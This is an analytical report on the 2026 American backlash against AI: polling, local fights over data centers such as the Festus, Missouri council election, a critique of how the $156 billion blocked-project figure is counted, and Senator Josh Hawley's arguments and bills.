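# Political and industry responses to the 2026 American backlash against AI

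## The public backlash of spring 2026

In 2026 American public opinion turned against artificial intelligence, a shift newspapers called the AI backlash. Polls, protests and votes showed rising hostility to AI, and even more to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The industry calls the largest of these hyperscale.

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal described the public mood in a report by Amrith Ramkumar, Katherine Blunt and Lindsay Ellis, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The report began with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whom a crowd booed when he told University of Arizona graduates that AI would bring a change "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before." Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, was also booed at another commencement for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution, and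 Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that the clip went viral.

Most of the Journal's evidence concerned local opposition to data centers. Dozens of communities from Maine to Arizona were trying to ban new ones. About 360,000 people had joined Facebook groups against them, roughly four times the December number, according to organizations fighting the construction. Data Center Watch, a research project, reported that local opponents had blocked or delayed projects with a total stated value of $156 billion in 2025. "People just feel like they're under siege," said Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who had proposed bills on data centers and AI companies.

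The reporters also mentioned "isolated acts of violence," and "isolated" is accurate. In early April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data center, and left a note under the doormat reading "NO DATA CENTERS." A few days later a 20-year-old Texas man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two days after that, two people allegedly shot at the same house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, described an escalating pattern, but also noted that nobody knew whether the two people in the car were targeting Altman. Three crimes in one month, one of them without a known motive, are weak evidence of a pattern. Altman responded with a blog post that called the public's anxiety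 about AI justified and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally."

### Why data centers became the target

A data center takes up land in a particular community and uses a lot of electricity, and often a lot of water for cooling. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans," didn't know what a data center was until they learned that one was coming 300 yards from their home. The plan called for more than four million gallons of water a day, according to Mickle's April report in the New York Times, *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*. Mr. Snyder sued, and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had backed the project.

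Data centers can anger people who live far from them because they can raise other customers' electricity bills. When a utility adds power plants and lines to serve one very large customer, regulators decide how to divide the cost between that customer and the other ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay the utility's regulated prices. The Journal found that thousands of people had filed sharply worded comments with regulators as utilities sought approval to power data centers.

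Two pollsters asked opponents of data centers for their reasons and got very different numbers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, offered a list of three reasons, and 72 percent of opponents picked electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The polling firm Gallup let people answer in their own words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, but only 18 percent named water and 18 percent energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Agreeing to an item on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, which probably accounts for most of the gap. The 72 percent figure is the share of opponents who picked electricity costs from a list,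 so it doesn't measure how many people oppose data centers because of power bills.

*Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), from the technology newsletter Platformer, judged that critics have often overstated water use, but counted higher electricity bills, tax breaks that take money from other services, greenhouse gases and constant low-frequency vibration as real harms to other people. It also noted that residents may have no influence over Congress but can delay almost any construction in their own town, a feature of American government that has little to do with AI.

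Some officials have backed moratoriums, which are temporary legal pauses on approving or building data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium after residents fought a proposal there. In May, Texas agriculture commissioner Sid Miller called for a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale development.

About a quarter of the public in both polls supported local data centers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of these supporters cited jobs and 53 percent cited tax revenue.

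### Jobs, children and concentrated wealth

Platformer's column also argued that fear of losing work to AI is a primary reason people oppose data centers. Gallup's open-ended answers don't support this very well. Most of the reasons opponents gave concerned resources, pollution, quality of life and local costs, and worries about AI itself appeared mainly among the rest. People may not tell a pollster everything they feel. But anger at data centers and anger at AI only partly overlap, so a politician or company that addresses complaints about data centers hasn't necessarily addressed the anger at AI.

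Fear about jobs was widespread. Seventy percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Among the youngest adults, the share was 81 percent. Only 30 percent of employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. The labor statistics were mixed. Platformer noted that unemployment was steady at 4.3 percent, but also cited payroll data from a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. In those data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year, while employment in exposed jobs across all ages had shrunk by just 0.2 percent.

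Parents worried about schooling and children's mental health. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education. The harm social media had already done also contributed to the backlash against the AI industry. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that harmed a young user. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who now chairs a conservative group called Humans First, told Mickle that the "monster of social media" was part of the reason she got involved.

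The people Mickle interviewed, including a pastor in Austin, a rock bassist in Boise and the Snyders, had little in common except a sense that the very rich in Silicon Valley would take the profits of AI while the middle and working classes covered the costs. That complaint fits the left and the populist right equally well, and the movement stretched from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont to Stephen Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Some newcomers joined older groups with ties to effective altruism, a philosophy whose followers include many people concerned about AI safety.

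In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Whether state legislatures can do more depends partly on preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It also depends on who wins elections, and the industry had begun to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them, much of it through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

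### What the polls measured

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent said more harm, up from 44 percent in April 2025, and 34 percent said more good, down from 38 percent. The share with no opinion fell further, from 18 percent to 11 percent, so the shift seems to have come more from undecided people making up their minds than from enthusiasts becoming disillusioned. It happened as AI use was growing, with the share who had used it to research a topic rising from 37 percent to 51 percent.

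Gallup's result drew more attention because it could be compared with opposition to nuclear power plants. Seventy-one percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent of adults opposed one strongly. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant nearby. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked about it in 2001. Majorities of both parties opposed a local data center, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose one strongly (56 percent to 39 percent).

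Gallup published these results on May 13, the same month as the booed speeches, but it conducted the interviews from March 2 to 18, before any of the events of April and May. A large majority already opposed local data centers in March.

The best evidence on whether opposition grew afterwards comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), because the center asked the same questions twice. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in June and July, but the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent.

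Several other pollsters asked about local construction later in the year. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports on a survey for The Economist. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the latest comparable figure, from after the November elections.

| Pollster | When | Opposed to a data center in their area |
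|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | survey ending in March 2026 | 49% |
| Jones (Gallup) | March 2–18 | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 61% |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | nearly two-thirds |
| Rasmussen Reports | published November 23 | 57% |

Differences in wording and method between polls can hide a real change in opinion. Annenberg and Gallup were 22 points apart at roughly the same time, so the right-hand column doesn't establish that opposition peaked in March. The pollsters do agree that opponents outnumbered supporters. Opinion of AI in general had not recovered by autumn. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported the finding in its title on October 21, from a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos.

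Some of this opinion is based on little knowledge of data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few people said they knew a lot about them. Such opinions can be easier to change, and a company might hope to do so, but people who know little about a data center can still vote against it.

In another poll, Gregory Ferenstein, working with researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether America should accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible. About 30 percent of Democrats, roughly half of Republicans, and 77 percent of technology founders said it should. "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly," Ferenstein told the Journal about the backlash. Executives at several leading AI laboratories had told Axios that the negative opinions surprised them.

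None of these questions measures how much AI matters to anyone's vote. Pollsters call this salience, meaning how important voters consider an issue, regardless of which side they take. A voter can detest the idea of a nearby data center and still choose a senator based on grocery prices. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tracked 39 political issues over the year to May 2026 and found that AI rose in importance faster than any other. It still ranked below the economy, immigration and foreign policy. National candidates therefore faced an electorate in which most voters leaned one way on AI but few yet considered it their top concern. Priorities could be very different in a town considering a data center project.

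### The Festus vote

Festus is a city of about 12,000 people on the Mississippi, half an hour south of St. Louis. In late 2025, CRG, the development arm of the construction company Clayco, announced plans for a $6 billion hyperscale data center there, run by an operator it had not yet named. Leader Publications reported that the city council voted unanimously on November 24 to rezone 370 acres of residential and undeveloped land for industry, after a hearing and meeting that lasted more than four hours. City Administrator Greg Camp called the project a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for local tax revenue.

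Residents organized against the plan and the council's handling of it, complaining that officials ignored them and dealt privately with the developer. According to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026), a public records request turned up messages in which city officials called the opposition group "uneducated," a word opponents often quoted.

According to Leader Publications' *Jefferson County voters pass property tax freeze; Arnold, Festus incumbents ousted*, the council approved the development agreement by 6 votes to 2 on March 30, at a special meeting in the high school gym, and the election took place eight days later, on April 7. This timing matches the Journal's account, which said voters removed four council members a week after they approved the project. Senator Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, incorrectly put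 the election "a few weeks later."

The Journal's wording also needs correcting, because only three of the four losers had voted for the agreement. Brian Wehner had supported earlier steps but voted against the agreement on March 30, and he still lost, with 20 percent of the vote in his ward. Voters seem to have been judging months of conduct rather than a single vote. Dan Moore, one of the winners, blamed secrecy and a feeling of being ignored as well as the data center itself.

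Four of the eight seats on the Festus city council were on the ballot, and all four incumbents lost. Together they received 456 votes, a little over a fifth of those cast. Turnout rose from 920 the year before to 2,126. Mayor Sam Richards told KMOX (*Festus residents oust council*) that a "vocal minority" had knocked on a lot of doors and that most citizens might still want the data center. Most residents did not vote, which supports his point, but the four winners, all of whom ran against the data center, together received 1,320 votes, more than the entire city had cast in the previous year's election.

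On the day of the Festus vote, voters in Independence, Missouri, also removed council members who had given tax breaks to a data center (KCUR, 2026). In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $15 billion campus, residents overwhelmingly passed a referendum that day to restrict future projects, the first of its kind according to *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* (Tomich, 2026).

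Winning the seats did not stop the data center, because the city had signed its contract with CRG before the election. Opponents were already collecting recall signatures at polling places on election day, and on April 8 they sued the city and the developer. Their recall petitions named the mayor and the three remaining council members who had backed the project. Another member had resigned, leaving four newcomers and the three targeted members on the council. On June 8 the council still refused to put the recalls on the ballot, because one of the newcomers, Allen McCarthy, voted with the targeted members. Leader Publications' *Festus City Council derails recalls* describes a crowd shouting McCarthy down. The city's lawyer had advised that the petitions alleged poor transparency but no unlawful act, which Missouri law requires for a recall. On August 31 a judge dismissed a court case over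 the recall elections, according to Carbery's *Festus council recall suit dismissed*.

CRG returned in June with a smaller design than the city's rules allowed. Its president said on October 15 that preliminary work was tentatively on target for November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*). The opponents' lawsuit was still open in early December, with a hearing set for December 10 on whether the judge could decide it without a trial.

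## What the $156 billion figure counts

The $156 billion figure is the combined announced value of data center projects that stopped or were delayed in 2025 amid local opposition, including projects that developers still intended to build. It is widely repeated as the amount the backlash cost the AI industry that year, but nobody has measured such a loss.

### From the tracker to the headline

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* put the "publicly disclosed values" of the projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at a minimum of $156 billion. The same page gives $152 billion for the year, without explaining the difference. The gap is small, but it's a reason not to treat either number as exact.

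News outlets at first reported the figure correctly. In May Fortune (2026) attributed it to Miquel Vila, the analyst who maintains Data Center Watch, and said it covered at least 48 projects. The Wall Street Journal also presented it as the value of at least 48 projects. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* then summarized the Journal's report under a headline that continued "And It Cost the Industry $156 Billion." The article itself followed the Journal in describing 48 projects "valued at" that sum, so only the headline mistook the projects' value for a cost to the industry. TechRadar's August article, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, also has a large number in its headline, but "worth of" correctly presents it as the projects' value.

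Entrepreneur also presents counts from two organizations as if they were one. Right after Data Center Watch's 48 projects, it adds that "a record 20 more" were canceled in the first quarter of 2026. The 20 come from Heatmap Pro, an intelligence platform that counts only projects canceled because of local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed that quarter. Going from 48 projects in a year to 20 in a quarter suggests that the pace rose by about two-thirds, but it rose sixfold in Data Center Watch's data and more than tripled in Heatmap's.

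Heatmap's series is easier to interpret. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reported two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year. Those 25 data centers would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) added that developers had canceled four more projects by February 2026 and that another four were unlikely to go ahead.

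### How Data Center Watch counts

Data Center Watch is a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs and describes itself as a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to large data centers. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) wrote that 10a Labs funds it. A firm that sells advice about political risk benefits when the risk looks large. This isn't a reason to dismiss its data, but outsiders can't check most of the data without paying. Data Center Watch publishes a short summary of each period and sells the rest. Its *Q2 2025 Update* cost $2,500, and the project-level data for the second half of 2025 are in a 36-page briefing with a price on request. The public summary doesn't divide the $156 billion between blocked and delayed projects, which anyone estimating a loss would need to know.

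Data Center Watch's first report is free and lists all of its projects. In Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, analysts examined 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had data centers of more than 50 megawatts in planning or development. They searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements, and found 16 projects that fit one of two categories:

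- A project was blocked if local authorities had refused it or the developer had withdrawn it in response to local opposition.
- A project was delayed if its original schedule had slipped but the developer was still seeking approval. A lawsuit, a longer review or a demand for changes could be enough.

Under these definitions, the Festus project would probably count as delayed, with its full $6 billion included in the total, even though CRG expected to start preliminary work in November.

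The dollar values are those that had become public, presumably through the developer's own announcement in most cases. At least one, the $79 million listed for a data center in Santa Clara, California, is the price GI Partners paid for the property, not the value of the project. Three other projects, two of them Amazon's, had no disclosed investment and so added nothing to the total. Errors of this kind can make the total too high or too low.

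Of the $64 billion, Data Center Watch classed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. The blocked total may include money that developers still planned to spend. A single project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion of it. The developer, Tract, withdrew that project in May 2024, then three months later announced a similar one in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a distinct project, so it still counted the full $14 billion as blocked.

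Two other developers returned with new proposals. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal in Henrico County, Virginia, and returned in February 2025 with a smaller one for the same site. Provident Realty Advisors dropped a $1.3 billion project in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 and pursued another that summer in neighboring Burns Harbor. That project also met opposition and appears on the list as delayed. Without these three projects, the blocked projects total about $2 billion, or 3 percent of the $64 billion.

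The delayed column includes projects that had already won approval. Planners in Powhatan County, Virginia, put off a decision on a $3 billion data center in July 2024, and the county approved it in October. The Santa Clara project won approval after a five-month delay. Both were still listed at full value in March 2025.

But a delayed project can also be abandoned later. The largest project on the list was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, planned by QTS and Compass Datacenters. It made up more than a third of the $64 billion. Data Center Watch listed it as delayed because opponents were fighting it in court. In July 2026, according to S&P Global, QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield after protests and legal challenges. That appears to be the Digital Gateway.

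Data Center Watch warns in a note at the top of its report that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape," and mentions infrastructure, utility capacity and market conditions as other factors. Fortune and Entrepreneur both left out this warning.

### The totals since 2023

Data Center Watch gives the research period of its first report as May 2024 to March 2025, but the text refers to the last two years, and one of the 16 projects ended in July 2023. The website's menu now labels the report "2023-Q1 2025," which fits the contents better. The report's $64 billion total therefore built up over roughly nine quarters and isn't comparable with the quarterly totals that followed.

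Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* put the next total at $98 billion over about three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported the latest total, published in September for the second quarter of 2026, as $68 billion. The averages below are value divided by number of projects, and they are rough because some projects have no disclosed value.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Stated value | Average per project |
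|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | at least $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the annual total includes the $98 billion, 63 percent of the value for 2025 came from one quarter. The other 28 projects averaged about $2.1 billion, less than half the spring average, so a few very large projects probably account for much of the year's total. Heatmap's cancellations, however, came mostly in the second half of 2025. The two series don't necessarily conflict, since a project can be listed as delayed for months before its developer cancels it, but they suggest different times for the peak of opposition.

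Data Center Watch also reported that opponents had blocked or delayed 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025, or 66 percent. This percentage doesn't measure how often data center proposals fail in general, because it excludes proposals that nobody protested.

The number of blocked and delayed projects jumped in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that active opposition groups had grown from 396 to 833 in three months. (The 188 groups in Fortune's May article was Data Center Watch's total for mid-2025.) The number of groups then barely grew, reaching 843 in September according to 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, though the number of projects was still more than double that of a year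 earlier.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described local governments that restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031. The tracker can't count projects that developers never propose, so very successful opposition could eventually produce a low total.

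Adding the quarterly totals together may count some projects twice. Data Center Watch's public pages include no rule against counting the same project in more than one quarter, and a lawsuit can keep a project in the delayed category for years. Its September briefing linked to an article about "Nearly $200 Billion Worth of Data Center Projects," roughly the total for the first two quarters of 2026. That total is correct only if no project was counted in both quarters.

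Another tracker, run by the climate company Relae, provides figures for the third quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reported that community opposition had stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year before. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, which matches the total in Data Center Watch's first report only by coincidence. Johnson's article also gives "$271 million" for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. That must be a misprint for $271 billion, since the investment halted in a single quarter was $64 billion.

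### What a stopped project costs

Suppose a developer announces a $2 billion data center. The developer expects the finished building to be worth $300 million more than its remaining costs, and discounts future profit at 10 percent a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. Residents object, and one of three things happens.

If the council approves the project six months late, the developer still spends the $2 billion and gets its building, but it loses about $14 million because the profit arrives later, and perhaps $3 million in extra legal fees. If the developer moves to the next county and starts a year late, the delay costs it about $27 million, and repeating the engineering and site studies costs perhaps $15 million. If it gives up altogether, it loses the $300 million it expected to gain, but it keeps the $2 billion and can invest it in something else.

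| Outcome | Data Center Watch category | Value added to the total | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | Delayed | $2 billion | $17 million |
| Move to the next county | Blocked | $2 billion | $42 million |
| Cancellation | Blocked | $2 billion | $300 million |

The numbers are invented, and a real delay could cost much more. Fortune reported that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't get enough computing power to meet demand, and a cloud company with customers waiting loses sales every month that a building is late. But the industry can lose less than the developer does, because a competitor may build for the same customer somewhere else. If the project is proposed again in the next county and opponents fight it there too, the second proposal adds another $2 billion to the tracker's total, even though the developer has lost far less than $4 billion.

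Fortune's May article also compared the blocked projects with technology companies' capital spending. The credit rating agency Moody's had just raised its forecast for six large cloud companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, to $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027. Fortune put the blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's spending. It didn't show its calculation, but $64 billion is about 8 percent of $785 billion, and $156 billion is about 20 percent.

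This comparison doesn't measure loss. Companies build large data centers in phases over several years, so only part of a project's value would fall in any one year's budget. Spread evenly over five years, the $156 billion would come to about $31 billion a year, or 4 percent of the Moody's forecast. Many of the developers, such as Tract and Provident, also aren't among the six companies. And a company that can't build in one town can spend the same budget in another.

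The $156 billion is better compared with the value of other projects. In August the market research firm Industrial Info Resources was tracking about 2,441 American data centers that developers planned to start building between 2026 and the end of 2028, worth about $2.48 trillion in total. The $156 billion is about 6 percent of that. The periods don't match, and developers will drop many of the planned projects for reasons unrelated to local opposition, so the 6 percent is only a rough guide to scale.

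### Whether construction slowed

Many data centers open late. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 would open late because of power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026), but Sightline's database listed only nine cancellations.

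In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about Chinese electrical parts, and other outlets turned it into a claim that half of the year's American data center capacity faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed this claim in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction with satellite images and local filings. Sightline had found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States for 2026, but SemiAnalysis counted more than that at two companies alone. Its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent over six months. Patrizio (2026) still repeated the 50 percent figure in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

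Knuhtsen and colleagues think that opposition mostly kills proposed projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. There are many such proposals. In April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly from data centers, though demand in the state has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Experienced developers often hold land in several places and withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, so that other counties have no public rejection to cite.

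SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and the article is partly an advertisement for them. Its argument also has a gap, because one would expect a steady forecast for 2026 whether or not the opposition matters. By the firm's own account, a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so few of the projects that residents stopped in 2025 would have opened in 2026. Any effect would show up around 2028 or later, if developers run short of communities willing to accept data centers.

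Opposition can slow a well-funded project too, as it did at an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus was going to run on gas turbines on the site. State regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. Oracle dropped the turbines in favor of fuel cells, which still needed gas from a pipeline that didn't exist. The state land office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, though in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Residents slowed the project at every stage, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the missing pipeline might have delayed it anyway.

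Other projects have been delayed without local opposition. At a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, late deliveries stretched the first phase from four months to six, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment extended it to 10 or 11. Some manufacturers of grid equipment have sold out their main production lines three to four years ahead, and in several metropolitan areas a grid connection takes seven to ten years. Moody's considered chip shortages a more pressing constraint than local opposition. For data centers due in the next year or two, equipment and power are probably a bigger problem than opposition, which has more influence over where companies can build later ones.

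Some investors feared that cancellations would reduce orders for equipment makers such as Vertiv. Knuhtsen and colleagues disagreed, because most of the canceled projects had never ordered any equipment, and a manufacturer with a queue of several years can give a vacant slot to the next buyer. The cloud companies have more to lose from delays. According to Fortune, the three largest had signed $379 billion in leases that hadn't yet begun, and those leases depend on particular sites opening on particular dates.

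None of this had visibly reduced construction by the autumn. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the delays, cancellations and moratoriums but reported that the number of data centers breaking ground was still rising fast.

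## Josh Hawley's case against the AI industry

Josh Hawley has represented Missouri in the Senate since 2019. He chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, which has held hearings on chatbots' effects on children. By the end of 2026 he had sponsored or cosponsored at least seven bills that would restrict AI companies or data centers. In November he became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers.

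Hawley makes a moral argument and a separate electoral one, often in the same speech. The moral argument is that AI, as the industry is building it, will take away the work and independence that citizens of a republic need. The electoral argument is that Republicans will lose voters if they side with the AI companies.

### Work and self-government

Hawley gave the longest version of the moral argument on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began by comparing technology executives to Gilgamesh, the king of Mesopotamian legend who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He said the executives' real creed was transhumanism, the belief that people should use science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He quoted the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself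 "in a few of us human beings," and emphasized the words "a few of us." Hawley argued that a movement that wants to leave ordinary human limits behind has no place for farmers and construction workers, and that America can't accept it without giving up its belief in the worth of the common man.

An essay from 1957 is poor evidence of what AI executives want now. The newsletter Faster, Please!, which favors rapid growth, ridiculed the speech for presenting the AI revolution as mostly "a transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites." But Hawley also said that AI was serving transhumanist goals regardless of what its promoters believed, and if that is true, their motives don't matter much.

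Hawley's argument about work is stronger, and it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. He put it most clearly in a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact, saying that voting every few years doesn't make people free if they depend on others for everything else. He argues that most people get their independence from paid work. If companies use AI to replace workers instead of making them more productive, those workers lose their independence along with their wages, leaving the republic with fewer citizens who can stand up for themselves.

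In his June 2026 op-ed for The Free Press, Hawley rejected Silicon Valley's proposed remedy, a universal basic income paid regularly to everyone regardless of work, because he thinks paying a man to do nothing makes his problem worse. A supporter could reply that a guaranteed payment also gives workers a kind of independence, since they rely less on any one employer. Hawley answers that people need to feel they have earned their place in a community, a belief he says comes from his Christian faith.

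Hawley relies on the AI industry, which he distrusts, for his predictions about jobs. In the 2025 speech he cited a chief executive who had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Such predictions also advertise the power of the industry's products, and Hawley scoffed at the industry's forecasts of enormous economic growth. At the rate of decline that Brynjolfsson's team found for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, about 18 percent of those jobs would disappear in five years, a serious loss but far less than half.

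Hawley has also been inconsistent about how far he would go to protect jobs. In 2025 he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments, but none of his seven bills would reserve any job for humans. In the op-ed he asked only that the government find out what is happening in the job market and help workers adapt.

Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the op-ed on a Chicago radio program, according to *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong* from Chicago's Morning Answer. She thought elected officials were no better at foreseeing or directing technology than the people who understand it, and pointed out that the same government had run up $40 trillion in debt. She added that anyone who worries about Elon Musk controlling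 AI should worry much more about the Chinese Communist Party.

Hawley had answered part of Melugin's criticism in the Compact interview. He said he didn't believe in "heavy-handed regulation," because regulators can't keep up with a complex and changing society. He wanted a few national guardrails instead. A rule that only humans may drive would be heavy-handed by almost any standard, so the criticism applies better to the 2025 speech than to most of Hawley's bills.

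Hawley has less of an answer to the worry that limits at home would slow American companies competing with China. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* reported in January 2026 that another of his proposals would restrict AI collaboration with China. That might slow Chinese companies, but it doesn't address the effect of domestic limits on American ones. The worry hardly applies to a ban on companion chatbots for children, but it matters much more for a moratorium on data centers.

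### Advice to Republicans

In his 2025 speech, Hawley asked his party to turn against some of the technology executives whom President Trump hosted for dinner down the street the same day. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* describes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sitting next to Trump while Sam Altman thanked the president for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation."

In the January interview with Axios, he recommended that Republicans rally around lowering electricity rates and protecting children from chatbots. He said Congress had "a moral imperative" to make sure AI was good for people, but he also talked about voters who already thought their bills were too high. In February he predicted to E&E News that if Republicans didn't get the message on energy costs, voters would make sure they did, and that "it'll probably be unpleasant" (Davidson and Portuondo, *Trump wants to move on data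 centers. Not so much Congress*, 2026).

On June 4, Hawley told a gala for American Compass, a conservative think tank that puts workers' interests ahead of free-market orthodoxy, that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of "the covenant," by which he meant the moral commitments that hold the nation together. *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), published by his Senate office, quotes him calling this perhaps the party's defining choice of the next half century.

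The polls support his advice on electricity better than his advice on AI in general. Republicans opposed local data centers less strongly than Democrats did, and voters ranked AI below the economy. Power bills are part of the economy to the voters who pay them, while few voters are likely to choose a senator because of transhumanism.

### The bills on chatbots, liability, jobs and data

None of the seven bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and only the GUARD Act is known to have passed a committee.

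| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | Who could enforce it | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | People whose data or work a company used, by suing | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Durbin, Hawley | Injured people, state attorneys general, US attorney general | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Introduced |
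| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt, Warner, Murphy | US attorney general | Passed committee 22–0 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Hawley, Warner | Department of Labor | Introduced |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Secretary of Energy | Sent to committee |
| No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act | September 2026 | Hawley | Probably the Internal Revenue Service | Introduced |

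Richard Blumenthal, Richard Durbin, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy are Democrats, and Katie Britt is a Republican. Every proposal in the table except the tax bill has a Democratic lead sponsor.

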